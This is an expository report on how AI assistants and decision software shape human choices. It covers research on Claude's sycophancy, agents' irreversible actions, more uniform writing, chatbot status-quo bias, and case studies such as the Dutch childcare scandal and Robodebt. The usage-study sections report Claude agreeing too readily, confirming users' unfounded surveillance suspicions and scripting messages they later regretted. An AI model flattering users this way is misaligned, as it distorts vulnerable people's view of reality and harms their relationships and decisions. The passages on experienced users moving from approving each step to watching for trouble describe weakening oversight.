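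The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain despite considerable error. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. Because software made up about 40% of all conversations, an assistant that people used less for programming would probably have a higher overall rate, even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

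In one group of severe cases, users suspected that somebody was watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and events at work as proof. In another, users asked what to text a romantic interest and received complete scripts, including how many hours to wait before sending them. Claude seldom made things up. It most often risked distorting someone's view of reality by agreeing too readily, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which Claude could know only from the user's account. Users generally asked for these verdicts and scripts, and few argued with the answers.

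The evidence of actual harm comes from what users wrote later in the same conversation. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most people who had adopted a false belief kept it, but people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to report it. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high, because a user who credits Claude with a new belief may have already held it, and some of the relationships would have ended anyway.

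These ratings also do not measure influence. A man who sees a doctor because Claude sensibly told him to has been influenced, but his conversation would count as harmless. The conversations of the analysts in the farming trial, who accepted one defensible method over another, would probably count as harmless too. The study is informative about rare conversations that could badly mislead one person, but it would not detect a slight lean that affected everybody.

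### Why the rate rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but keeps those that users have rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 rated conversations to look for changes between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

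The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 roughly coincided with the increase but probably doesn't fully explain it. The increase was spread over several months, and a change of model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Conlon and Schwardmann's test of 102 models also found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, although it used only short opening messages on practical problems.

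People may instead have started asking about different things. Relationships, health and other risky topics did become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can explain only part of the increase. The users may have changed too. Signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, became much more frequent. Researchers can't tell from transcripts whether Claude had attracted more people in trouble or whether people had become more willing to talk about their troubles.

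The rate could also have risen without any change in the risky conversations, if people rated fewer of the others. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 40 are risky and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If the models improve and those complaints disappear, 40 of the remaining 600 rated conversations are risky, and the rate rises from 4% to 6.7%.

Sharma and colleagues suspect that several of these causes contributed. Anthropic could isolate the effect of the models by sending the same opening messages to old and new versions of Claude and comparing the answers. Researchers can't isolate it from the records alone, which is also why the WildChat test of whether feedback narrows what people write about was inconclusive.

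### What users reward

User ratings can reflect only the harm that users notice. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and was similar across topics. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also scored above average. Those with signs of actual harm to users' actions or value judgments scored far below average, probably because many of these users had expressed regret.

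The finding agrees with the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which most people chose to stay with a flattering chatbot when the subject was their own lives. But the finding is weaker evidence of what people prefer, because users choose which conversations to rate and none of these users saw how a less obliging chatbot would have answered.

Training models to earn such ratings could create a feedback loop that makes risky answers more common. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of that loop, the preference model, which developers use in training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, such as telling a user outright what she should value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers examined which ones a preference model scored highest as they gave it more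 answers to choose from.

Stronger selection with this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, made little difference to the share of disempowering answers. Users appeared to prefer such answers, but the model's scores neither favored nor penalized them, so a developer who wanted fewer would have to train for that specifically.

### Agents and actions that cannot be undone

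AI agents carry out actions themselves, rather than only giving advice that a user can ignore. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. Claude classified 0.8% of all the actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as involving a person in some way, though checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. The records also don't show whether actions such as trades ordered by Claude really took place, so some may have been simulated.

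The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 actions. Anthropic could not link them into longer tasks, so nobody knows how many tasks included one. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a task of 100 actions would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The true figure could be much lower, since irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of agents. A customer service agent sends emails all day, while a coding agent may never send any. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in the sample, and an edit to a program is usually easy to undo.

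Counting actions one at a time also misses changes that become irreversible only when many actions add up. Suppose an employer's agent moves each job application it rejects into a folder. Each move counts as reversible because anyone could move the application back. A year later, the applicants have taken other jobs, and the employer has let go of the staff who used to read applications. No single move caused these changes, and moving the files back would not undo them.

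A person can also take part in an action without having decided it. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching for trouble may be a sensible way to catch a broken program, but it is less likely to catch an agent that keeps choosing the same one of two reasonable methods. The farming trial suggests that approving each choice would not have helped much either.

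### More uniform writing

Conversation records belong to the companies that run the chatbots, but anyone can study published writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They scored each text for complexity and measured, month by month, how widely the scores varied among stories on Reddit, articles from the local news site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. A fall in that variance would mean that people's writing had become more alike in complexity.

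| Type of text | Variance before ChatGPT | Sudden drop at its release | Downward shift in the trend afterwards | AI use predicts later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Yes | Yes, but only just significant | No |
| Computer science abstracts | Already falling | No | Yes | Yes |

All three trends turned downwards after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last column reports a Granger test, which checks whether the amount of AI-written text in earlier months helps forecast the variance. The test used the previous five months of data for the abstracts and the previous 20 for Reddit. Using 20 meant estimating about 40 quantities from 63 months of data, so the Reddit result deserves less confidence. The test can't rule out a third cause that affected AI use first and writing later. The local news articles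 are the most puzzling, because the drop came immediately, before many reporters could have started using ChatGPT, and AI use did not predict what followed.

In a controlled test, the same team had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. Where the change was statistically significant, the variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%. The variance rose by 23% in one of the 12 main combinations of model, instruction and type of text, so how uniform the writing becomes depends partly on which model people use and what they ask it to do.

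The 21% to 50% fall in variance applies only to texts that a model has rewritten, though journalists could easily mistake it for a change in published writing. If a model rewrote a fifth of a community's texts without changing their average complexity, the variance across all the community's texts would fall by only 4% to 10%. The models tested are also several generations old.

### Style is not opinion

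The rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning. Sourati and colleagues used software to score how similar each new version was to its original, with 1 meaning the same, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Such scores are a good measure of whether two texts share a subject, but they can stay high after a small change that matters, such as dropping a "probably".

The models removed some clues about the writers. Software that guessed authors' age, politics or personality from their writing became about six points less accurate on a 100-point scale after the models rewrote the text, though it still did better than chance. Rewriting also skewed the guesses, making authors seem older, less empathetic and more often male. After GPT-3.5 polished a set of political speeches, the software more often mistook Republican speakers for Democrats. The model had changed some of the verbal habits that distinguish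 the two groups but kept most of what the speakers said.

These changes can matter even if people's opinions stay the same. Psychologists use word choice to study mental health, and some employers use it to assess applicants. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, warns that such assessments could become less reliable. A frightened tenant's AI-polished letter may also seem less urgent to a reader than one she had written herself.

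The autocomplete experiments showed that opinions can change along with wording, but word counts don't measure opinions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that AI may standardise reasoning as well as language. To test that on published text, researchers would have to compare the positions people take and the reasons they give, which complexity scores don't record.

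### The same favourite words in many languages

Most studies of AI's effect on vocabulary concern English, especially scientific English, where words such as "delve" suddenly became common. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for similar changes in news writing. To find out which words AI overuses, Juzek cut news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half and had GPT-4.1-mini complete them. In 100,000 English sentences, the model used the verb "emphasize" 5,180 times near the start of its half, while the journalists had used it 16 times.

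The model overused words with similar meanings in unrelated languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among its most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns such as "importance" in 20. Juzek then measured how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024 their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while words that the model used about as often as journalists did became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in eight.

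The earlier period fell during the pandemic, when the news was unusual, so some words might have changed in frequency without AI. This is less of a concern because, in the ten languages with records going back to 2012, the frequency of three groups of favourite words stayed fairly steady until 2022 and then rose considerably. A more serious problem is that the mix of websites in the collection changed over the years, and Juzek didn't have the information about individual sources needed to correct for this. That could be why the words became 89% more common in Romanian but 33% less common in Persian.

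The effect also shrinks as the list gets longer. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise was 9.9%. The lists also differ between companies, and Gemini's had much less in common with GPT's than Claude's did. If journalists moved to a different assistant, some of these words might become less common again.

Juzek does not claim that AI caused the rise, or that languages are becoming more alike overall. Journalists may be publishing sentences that AI wrote, or they may have picked up its vocabulary from reading AI text. An editor can reverse the first by banning AI drafts, but a reporter who has come to like the word "emphasize" will go on using it.

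News writing may not become more uniform in content even if its vocabulary does. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI rewriting can widen the range of meanings. Readers would then get more variety but be less able to see where the information came from.

### How varied are the answers?

In an audit, researchers ask many models the same questions and compare their answers. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, such as "write me an essay about K-pop". They then used software to split 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims and group the claims that meant the same thing.

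To measure variety, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use for counting species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The formula gives the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. If a model makes four different claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one of them makes up 70% of its output and the others 10% each, its diversity is about 2.6.

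Diversity rose over roughly three years in every family of models except Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-5, the most varied model in the study, scored 2,621 on average, while the first 40 pages of a Google search for each topic scored 3,110. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less varied than search. (*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release, describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but 18.7% is how much more varied search was than GPT-5.) The real gap is probably larger, because the 40 pages did not include everything on the web about each topic. But OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and if the trend has continued, its newer models may have narrowed the gap.

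GPT-5 was far from typical. A typical model answering from memory scored about 940, less than a third of the score for search. Giving models relevant web pages raised the score to about 1,600. Large models gave less varied answers than small ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so fall back on the same material. Web pages helped most on general topics and on subjects from a few countries, including the United States. The researchers searched from the United States, so they may have found a poorer selection of pages for other countries.

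They also compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia. On topics from five of eight countries outside the United States, the answers drew significantly more on the English edition than on the local-language edition. The reverse was not true for any of the eight. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of those five countries is therefore more likely to get the version told abroad.

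These findings don't show that people who use chatbots know less than people who search. Hardly anyone reads 40 search results on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways. If most people read only Google's top result, they may all learn the same few facts, and a chatbot that words its answer differently for each of them might give the population more varied information. The measure also counts every distinct claim, whether true or false, so a model could score higher by making more mistakes.

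A model that is able to give varied answers can still recommend the same thing nearly every time, as Claude Code did in the farming trial. Audits therefore need to measure both the range of answers models can give and what they recommend.

### Advice that favours what already exists

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an audit of chatbot recommendations by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In another prompt, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advises keeping it.

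The researchers built 24 scenarios of this kind on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version both as a new plan and as an existing one. That came to 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots advised going ahead with about 70% of existing plans but only 34% of new ones. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

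ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. This sounds more dramatic than the percentages because odds exaggerate the differences between them. Odds of 70 to 30 are about 4.5 times odds of 34 to 66. The published ratio is higher, probably because it compares matching versions of each scenario instead of overall averages.

Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. A user who asked a second chatbot to check the first would therefore probably hear the same preference again and have some reason to feel reassured. Performative power measures one company at a time, so it would not detect a preference that all six chatbots share.

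The researchers saw no strong sign of status quo bias in suggestions for recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or for home heating, 21% of which were heat pumps. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative. The suggestion may also be good advice, since a person who already has a charger at home has less reason to go back to petrol.

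People favour the status quo too, so a chatbot that does the same may just recommend what its user would have done anyway. It adds to the user's bias only if its own preference is stronger. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when action might have helped more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, which did not happen with people. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports similar caution on climate policy.

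How far this lean changes decisions depends on how many people follow it. Suppose one official in ten asks a chatbot about a plan, and three in ten of those do whatever it advises. The 36-point gap in its advice would then become a gap in decisions of

0.1 × 0.3 × 36 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

The part due to AI would be smaller, because these officials would have favoured existing plans to some extent anyway. Nobody has measured either share.

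This lean works against a new policy until a government adopts it and in its favour from then on, unlike a political slant, which has a fixed direction. Chatbots could therefore make it harder both to introduce a policy and to end one that has failed, including a trial that was meant to be temporary.

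## Case reports from institutions that delegated decisions

Audits and usage records show what AI systems recommend, but seldom what happens afterward to the people affected. Case reports can show this because they can follow one institution for years. The useful questions for each case are what the institution delegated, how long the effect went unseen, who noticed it, and what it took to undo.

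### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check. The model learned from past applications which features went with errors, and officials reviewed the new applications it scored highest. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one of the features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that officials could not see why an application had scored highly.

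The model only chose which parents to check, and officials decided what happened to them. Officials treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. A separate fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The parliamentary inquiry *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) criticised the government, parliament and the courts. The number of victims is a poor measure of the harm the model did, because a parent picked at random would have lost just as much.

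Each parent knew at once that something was wrong, but saw only their own case. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed a pattern among clients of a single agency. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, warned in 2017 that the office had acted unlawfully, but her superiors disregarded the warning. Journalists and members of parliament worked for two more years before the scandal broke, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents.

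The tax office could stop using the model in a day, but compensating the victims is taking much longer. By October 2026 about 70,000 people had applied and 44,000 had been recognised as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which gives the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, puts the cost up to the end of 2025 at about €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation to parents. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. Families can also get help with debts and other support. One that used every scheme except the one for additional damage received about €117,500 in all, according to an earlier government answer to the Tweede Kamer.

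The repair operation has also made many mistakes. Its quick first check turned down 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised. Judges ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five. In June 2026 the Council of State, a high administrative court, concluded that penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

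The remaining work is mostly claims for additional damage, such as lost income or a lost home. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) counted more than 20,000 of these by June and expected about 26,000. Most parents choose to go through a foundation that hears their story and works out a sum. The foundation's own report, Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel's *Leermonitor* (2026), shows 2,880 parents settled and 6,181 in progress at the end of July. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation was finishing about 300 cases a month and needed to finish at least 675. At 300 a month, the cases already in progress would take until about April 2028, past the government's target of the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported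 in October that a year's delay would cost around €200 million. The bill could also grow because a court in The Hague held the state liable on November 25 for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

Some of the compensation may have gone to parents who weren't wronged. The newspaper NRC reported in June that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about it, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. The disputed records show that the tax office sent parents a standard letter, but not whether or how they replied, and the ministry's files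 don't show what would have happened to each family if the tax office had treated it correctly. To find out who was wronged, the ministry would have to assess everyone again, and Palmen has refused to put parents through that.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, not machine learning. A program divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency.

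Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. While studying, she reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight. The program spreads her earnings evenly over the year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit stops at that income, she appears to owe A$6,500, although she reported her income correctly. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students seldom have them, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

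Robodebt automated the calculation of debts and shifted the work of checking them from officials to recipients. Previously, a mismatch with tax records was a reason for an official to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before, since the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some people could not respond because of disability or distress. With officials largely removed from the process, the agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

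Little about this effect was hidden. The scheme began in 2015 and was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Recipients, public servants and lawyers objected. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government did not appeal, which kept the question from reaching a level where rulings were public. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

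A Senate inquiry, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or nearly A$2,000 each. (A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.)

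Undoing the debts was easier than in the Netherlands because the error was the same for everyone. In 2020 the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, without having to review each case. It also settled a class action that year, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The worst harm could not be undone. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

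Robodebt is informative about AI because its method was so simple. Anyone could show with basic arithmetic that it was wrong, yet it lasted four years. More transparent software would not have helped much, since the people who understood the error had no power to stop the scheme. An AI system that made similar mistakes for reasons nobody could reconstruct would be harder to challenge, and its victims might not be able to prove it wrong with a payslip.

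### Rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Many of its customers compete for the same tenants, and the software drew on private data from all of them, including the rents in newly signed leases. Landlords let the software propose each rent but could override it.

Tenants had little chance of noticing the software's effect on their rent, because they didn't know what their landlords would have charged without it. The software had been in use for well over a decade when the news organisation ProPublica brought it to wide attention in October 2022. Tenants sued, and in August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states did too.

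Pricing software could raise rents without weakening competition. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings that adopted the software with buildings that did not. Adopters raised rents more when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, as a well-informed landlord would do anyway. The researchers therefore tested whether each landlord was maximising its own profit or whether landlords using the same software were behaving partly like one firm. The second explanation fitted better, and they estimated that this behaviour added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected flat. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The gap between the two estimates is a fair indication of their uncertainty, since both rely on a model of what landlords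 would have charged under normal competition, which nobody observed.

RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that the software also recommended lower rents, and that rents had risen because the country had too few homes. The shortage is real and probably explains far more of the rise than any software could. Landlords' freedom to reject recommendations is a weaker defence, because former employees told ProPublica that landlords accepted as many as 90% of them, and even a landlord who rejects one may start from the recommended figure and adjust it slightly.

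RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025, so the courts never decided who was right about the company's conduct in the government's case. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it calculates rents, to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and to change features that limited price cuts. In the tenants' lawsuits, Greystar, the largest US landlord, and more than 20 other companies agreed to pay over $141 million in total, less than 4% of the White House estimate of what pricing algorithms cost renters in 2023 alone.

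Changing the software was again the easy part, and it may not end the effect. The settlement addresses shared information, but a shared method is enough to create a monoculture, so landlords who use the same company's model can still get similar advice from public data.

### Doctors who had got used to help

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021, and from then on examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without it.

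Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less attentive when working without it.

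The study was observational, and its main weakness is that patients were not randomly assigned to be examined before or after the AI arrived. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things may have changed. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to the workload: the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more. The last row of the table also doesn't fit a simple explanation. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although randomised trials generally show that AI improves detection. The doctors' attention may have slipped so far that the AI could not make up for it, but I think it is at least as likely that the patients or working conditions had changed.

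A stronger test would assign doctors, rather than days, to work with or without AI, then take the AI away and see whether their detection recovers. The Polish study did not follow the doctors long enough to show this. It found a possible loss of skill within months, much sooner than problems were found in the benefits scandals, because the centres already recorded a meaningful detection rate and doctors still did some examinations without AI. If every examination had used AI, nobody could have measured any decline in unassisted detection.

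### Delegation inside an AI company

AI companies also delegate their own work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. If they overrate Claude's part by a constant amount, the 26% figure is too high but the increase is still real. Part of the increase could also be an illusion if staff began to describe their work differently over those six months.

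Human supervision can mean reading every line of code or looking only at the result of many steps. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They mostly handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and checked important code closely. Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, twice as many as six months earlier. The survey is a year older than the 26% estimate and probably understates how much staff delegate now.

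Engineers said that they kept design and high-level thinking for themselves, but design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in six months. One engineer compared the change to their use of Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed on their daily commute. In a later internal test, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

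Supervisors also need skills they may stop practising. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", something only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. Some staff worried about losing that experience, and some said junior colleagues came to them with fewer questions. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi raise the same concern in a paper described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, and add that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention. Evidence from other workplaces is mixed. In an MIT report on more than 20 companies, also described by EconoTimes, workers moved towards supervising automated systems, but the skills they needed did not change in any consistent way.

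Anthropic's case, unlike the others, involves no known harm, and the company itself noticed the change by measuring it. Its figures show who did the work, but not whether the research took a different direction as a result. The farming trial showed that people can supervise an agent throughout and still be swayed by its bias. The figures also don't show how well the teams would manage without Claude.

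### Which cases get written up

Disasters prompt inquiries much more often than successes or gradual declines do. Suppose 1,000 offices delegate a decision to software. Ten cause a disaster, 200 gradually come to make slightly worse decisions, and 790 do well. If somebody investigates 80% of the disasters but only 1% of everything else, the published record will contain eight disasters, two gradual declines and about eight successes. Nearly half of the reports will describe disasters, although only 1% of the offices had one.

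Harm is also more likely to be recorded when it leaves documents behind. Parents and benefit recipients had letters demanding money, which they could check against receipts or payslips. A tenant whose rent was $25 too high had nothing to compare it with, and it took journalists and economists to find the effect. Someone who accepts a chatbot's choice between two reasonable options may leave no record.

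Amsterdam is a rare documented case of a correction made at low cost. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, much as the tax office's model had done for childcare. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened. City staff tested an early version for bias and found that it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. They reweighted the training data, which reduced the problem, then ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. In the pilot, the model showed a different bias, against Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people but was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000.

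Amsterdam could stop so easily because it did not yet depend on the model. Its caseworkers were still doing the job, so the city could compare the model with them and return to the existing procedure. The case is public because officials let reporters examine the model and its results. If an office quietly dropped a similar pilot, no collection of cases would include it.

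## Who is responsible for influence nobody chose

Investigators of the benefits scandals could name officials who had ignored warnings. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI system slightly changes the decisions of very many people. Everyone involved may be able to say truthfully that they hardly affected the outcome, or that they could not have known about it. Philosophers have argued over both excuses for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and European law now rejects them in some situations.

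### When no single act makes a noticeable difference

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that gives the same thousand victims an electric shock. No victim can feel any one shock, but together the shocks cause eight hours of agony. Each torturer can point out that nobody would have felt any better if he had not pressed his button.

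Parfit thought each of them acts as wrongly as a man who tortures one victim by himself, and he offered two explanations. The first is that pain may get worse by amounts too small to notice, in which case each torturer does a great deal of harm, thinly spread. The second is that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that the second explanation doesn't establish which acts belong to the set. A torturer whose button made no difference to the pain could deny that he was one of the people who caused it.

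Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky also discusses, argues that people share responsibility for a result when each intends to do a part in a joint project. His account covers a gang of torturers but not the millions of drivers who warm the climate or the millions of office workers who accept a chatbot's suggested wording, because neither group has a joint project.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that people who don't know whether their act will matter should look at its expected effect. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't change his order, but about one in 25 leads him to order another crate:

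expected effect of buying one chicken = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The answer is the same for any size of crate, so a shopper doesn't need to know the size. Kagan also denies that a case like Parfit's is possible. He argues that if someone raises the current in steps and asks a victim after each one whether he is in pain, the victim's answer must change from no to yes at some step, and that step made a difference he could feel. A critic could reply that a person on the border between discomfort and pain might give different answers at the same setting, so a changed answer doesn't prove a changed feeling.

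Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the arithmetic. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. By the reasoning used for chickens, each purchase should lead to about one extra shirt. But if sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one purchase pushes the total past 18,000 is about 1 in 80 billion, and its expected effect is 0.00000006 of a shirt.

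Kagan's reply therefore works when people have no idea how close the threshold is, but not when they know it is far away. Kagan accepts something similar, since he sees no objection based on consequences to a purchase the buyer knows will change nothing.

### One default for everyone

These arguments concern people who each do a little, whereas a developer that sets one default for all its users does a great deal at once. Suppose 100 million people are about to vote yes or no on a proposal, all of them use the same assistant, and without the assistant the yes share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. One voter who switches sides has about a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. A developer whose default raises the yes share by 1 percentage point moves a million votes and has a 1 in 10 chance of changing the result.

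If polls put the yes vote at 65%, both chances are near zero, as Budolfson's argument implies. But the default applies to every question people bring to the assistant, and some of those will concern close votes. We don't need a theory of sets of acts to hold the developer responsible, because the developer alone makes the difference that a million voters could make only together.

How serious the wrong is depends on how the harm is distributed as well as on the total. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) compares the torturers with a thousand "Inflictors", who each give a barely perceptible shock to a different thousand people. A million people feel a slight annoyance for eight hours, and nobody is in agony. McMahan thinks the Inflictors act less wrongly than the torturers, even though each causes as much pain in total, because none of them contributes to a great harm to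 any one person. A shopping agent that costs 100 million people a penny each takes £1 million but leaves nobody noticeably poorer. A bias in advice about disability benefits might involve less money and still be worse if the same few families keep losing out.

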